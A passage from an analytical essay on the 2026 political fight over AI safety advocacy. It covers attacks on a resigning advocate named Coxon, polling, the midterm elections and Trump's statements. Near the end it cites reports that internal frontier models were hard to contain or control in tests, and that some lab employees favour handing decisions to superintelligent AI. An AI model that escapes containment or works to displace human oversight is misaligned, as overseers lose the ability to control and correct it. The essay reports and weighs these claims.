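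Everyone who did this tracing had something at stake. Palantir sells products that depend on AI. But *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still works with Anthropic, so Sankar was criticizing people around a business partner. Goertzel wants to build the technology that Coxon wants to slow down. The Foundation for Freedom Online saw in AI safety the enemy it has always campaigned against. Johnston's publication belongs to an industry watchdog. Coxon told *TIME* that he hoped to become a public advocate on AI, so the attention was useful to him too.

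The *Stanford Review*'s investigation and Sankar's essay may be connected only by a shared dislike of effective altruism and by Peter Thiel, who co-founded both the *Review* and Palantir. By Wang's standard, the link through Thiel puts them in one network. As with RAND's grants, a map of connections looks much the same whether people are following instructions or merely agree. The shares that Coxon gave up are better evidence of his motives than any such map.

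No map can show whether AI is dangerous, either. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but warn that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

### Polls, votes and "guardrails"

The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public, if that was their aim. According to Johnston, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. Forlini thinks hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, and cites the Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

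She may be right, but no earlier poll with the same question is available. The polls from before Coxon's resignation were about data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and in two others at least 71% opposed having one nearby. So people were already angry with the industry, but mostly about things like electricity bills.

None of these polls measured *A*, the public's trust in the people giving the warnings. As in the front-group experiment, the attacks may have hurt the messengers without hurting their cause, so that the public grew more afraid of AI while thinking less of effective altruists. The 63% figure is compatible with that, but also with the attacks having had no effect.

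At least one important listener, Ted Cruz, was not put off. He had attacked RAND's AI work in 2024, but within about two days of Coxon's posts he called the risk "scary as hell". He had apparently become more willing to hear about catastrophe, though that summer's news would have frightened many people even without Coxon's posts.

The midterm elections in November are a rougher measure. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that had backed more Democrats would have looked successful whatever voters thought of AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm, reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned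 on jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. These are the nearer harms that did well in message tests, so the results are little evidence that talking about extinction wins votes. They do suggest that the attacks on "doomers" did not make support from safety groups a serious handicap.

Trump softened too. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This was much milder than calling the danger a hoax. But Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", so he may have changed his tone more than his policy. There is also no sign that his opinion of effective altruists improved.

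Some of the distrust that Coxon met may have resulted from other people's caution. In June, Transformer had argued that the AI safety community chose to work "largely behind the scenes" because it was afraid of setting off a race toward superintelligence, and that industry lobbyists and populist politicians were filling the gap. Many Americans may have first heard about the movement's grants and fellowships in September, from people who disliked it. If so, *A* is partly a burden that quiet advocates place on blunt ones, and it might have been smaller if more of the quiet ones had spoken up earlier.

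### What laboratory staff said in private

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if Coxon's warning had been a marketing stunt, since people at the AI companies should then have sounded calmer in private than in public.

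OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Neither company sounds as if it is responding to a false rumor. A leak about terrifyingly powerful models would also be odd publicity, since customers may never be allowed to buy them.

The next day, Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), which suited the critics better. Axios said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic answered that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should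 remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Sankar had written in September that the only thing these people agreed on about the future was "that you should not be in control of it". That is wrong about many people who fear extinction from AI, because they want to ban superintelligence so that humans stay in control. But Williams's complaint about handing the future to AI, made a few days before the Axios report, does seem to fit some Anthropic employees. Such an employee could have warned everyone about the risk of extinction for years without ever mentioning their views on handing the future to AI, which a voter might well consider more important to know.
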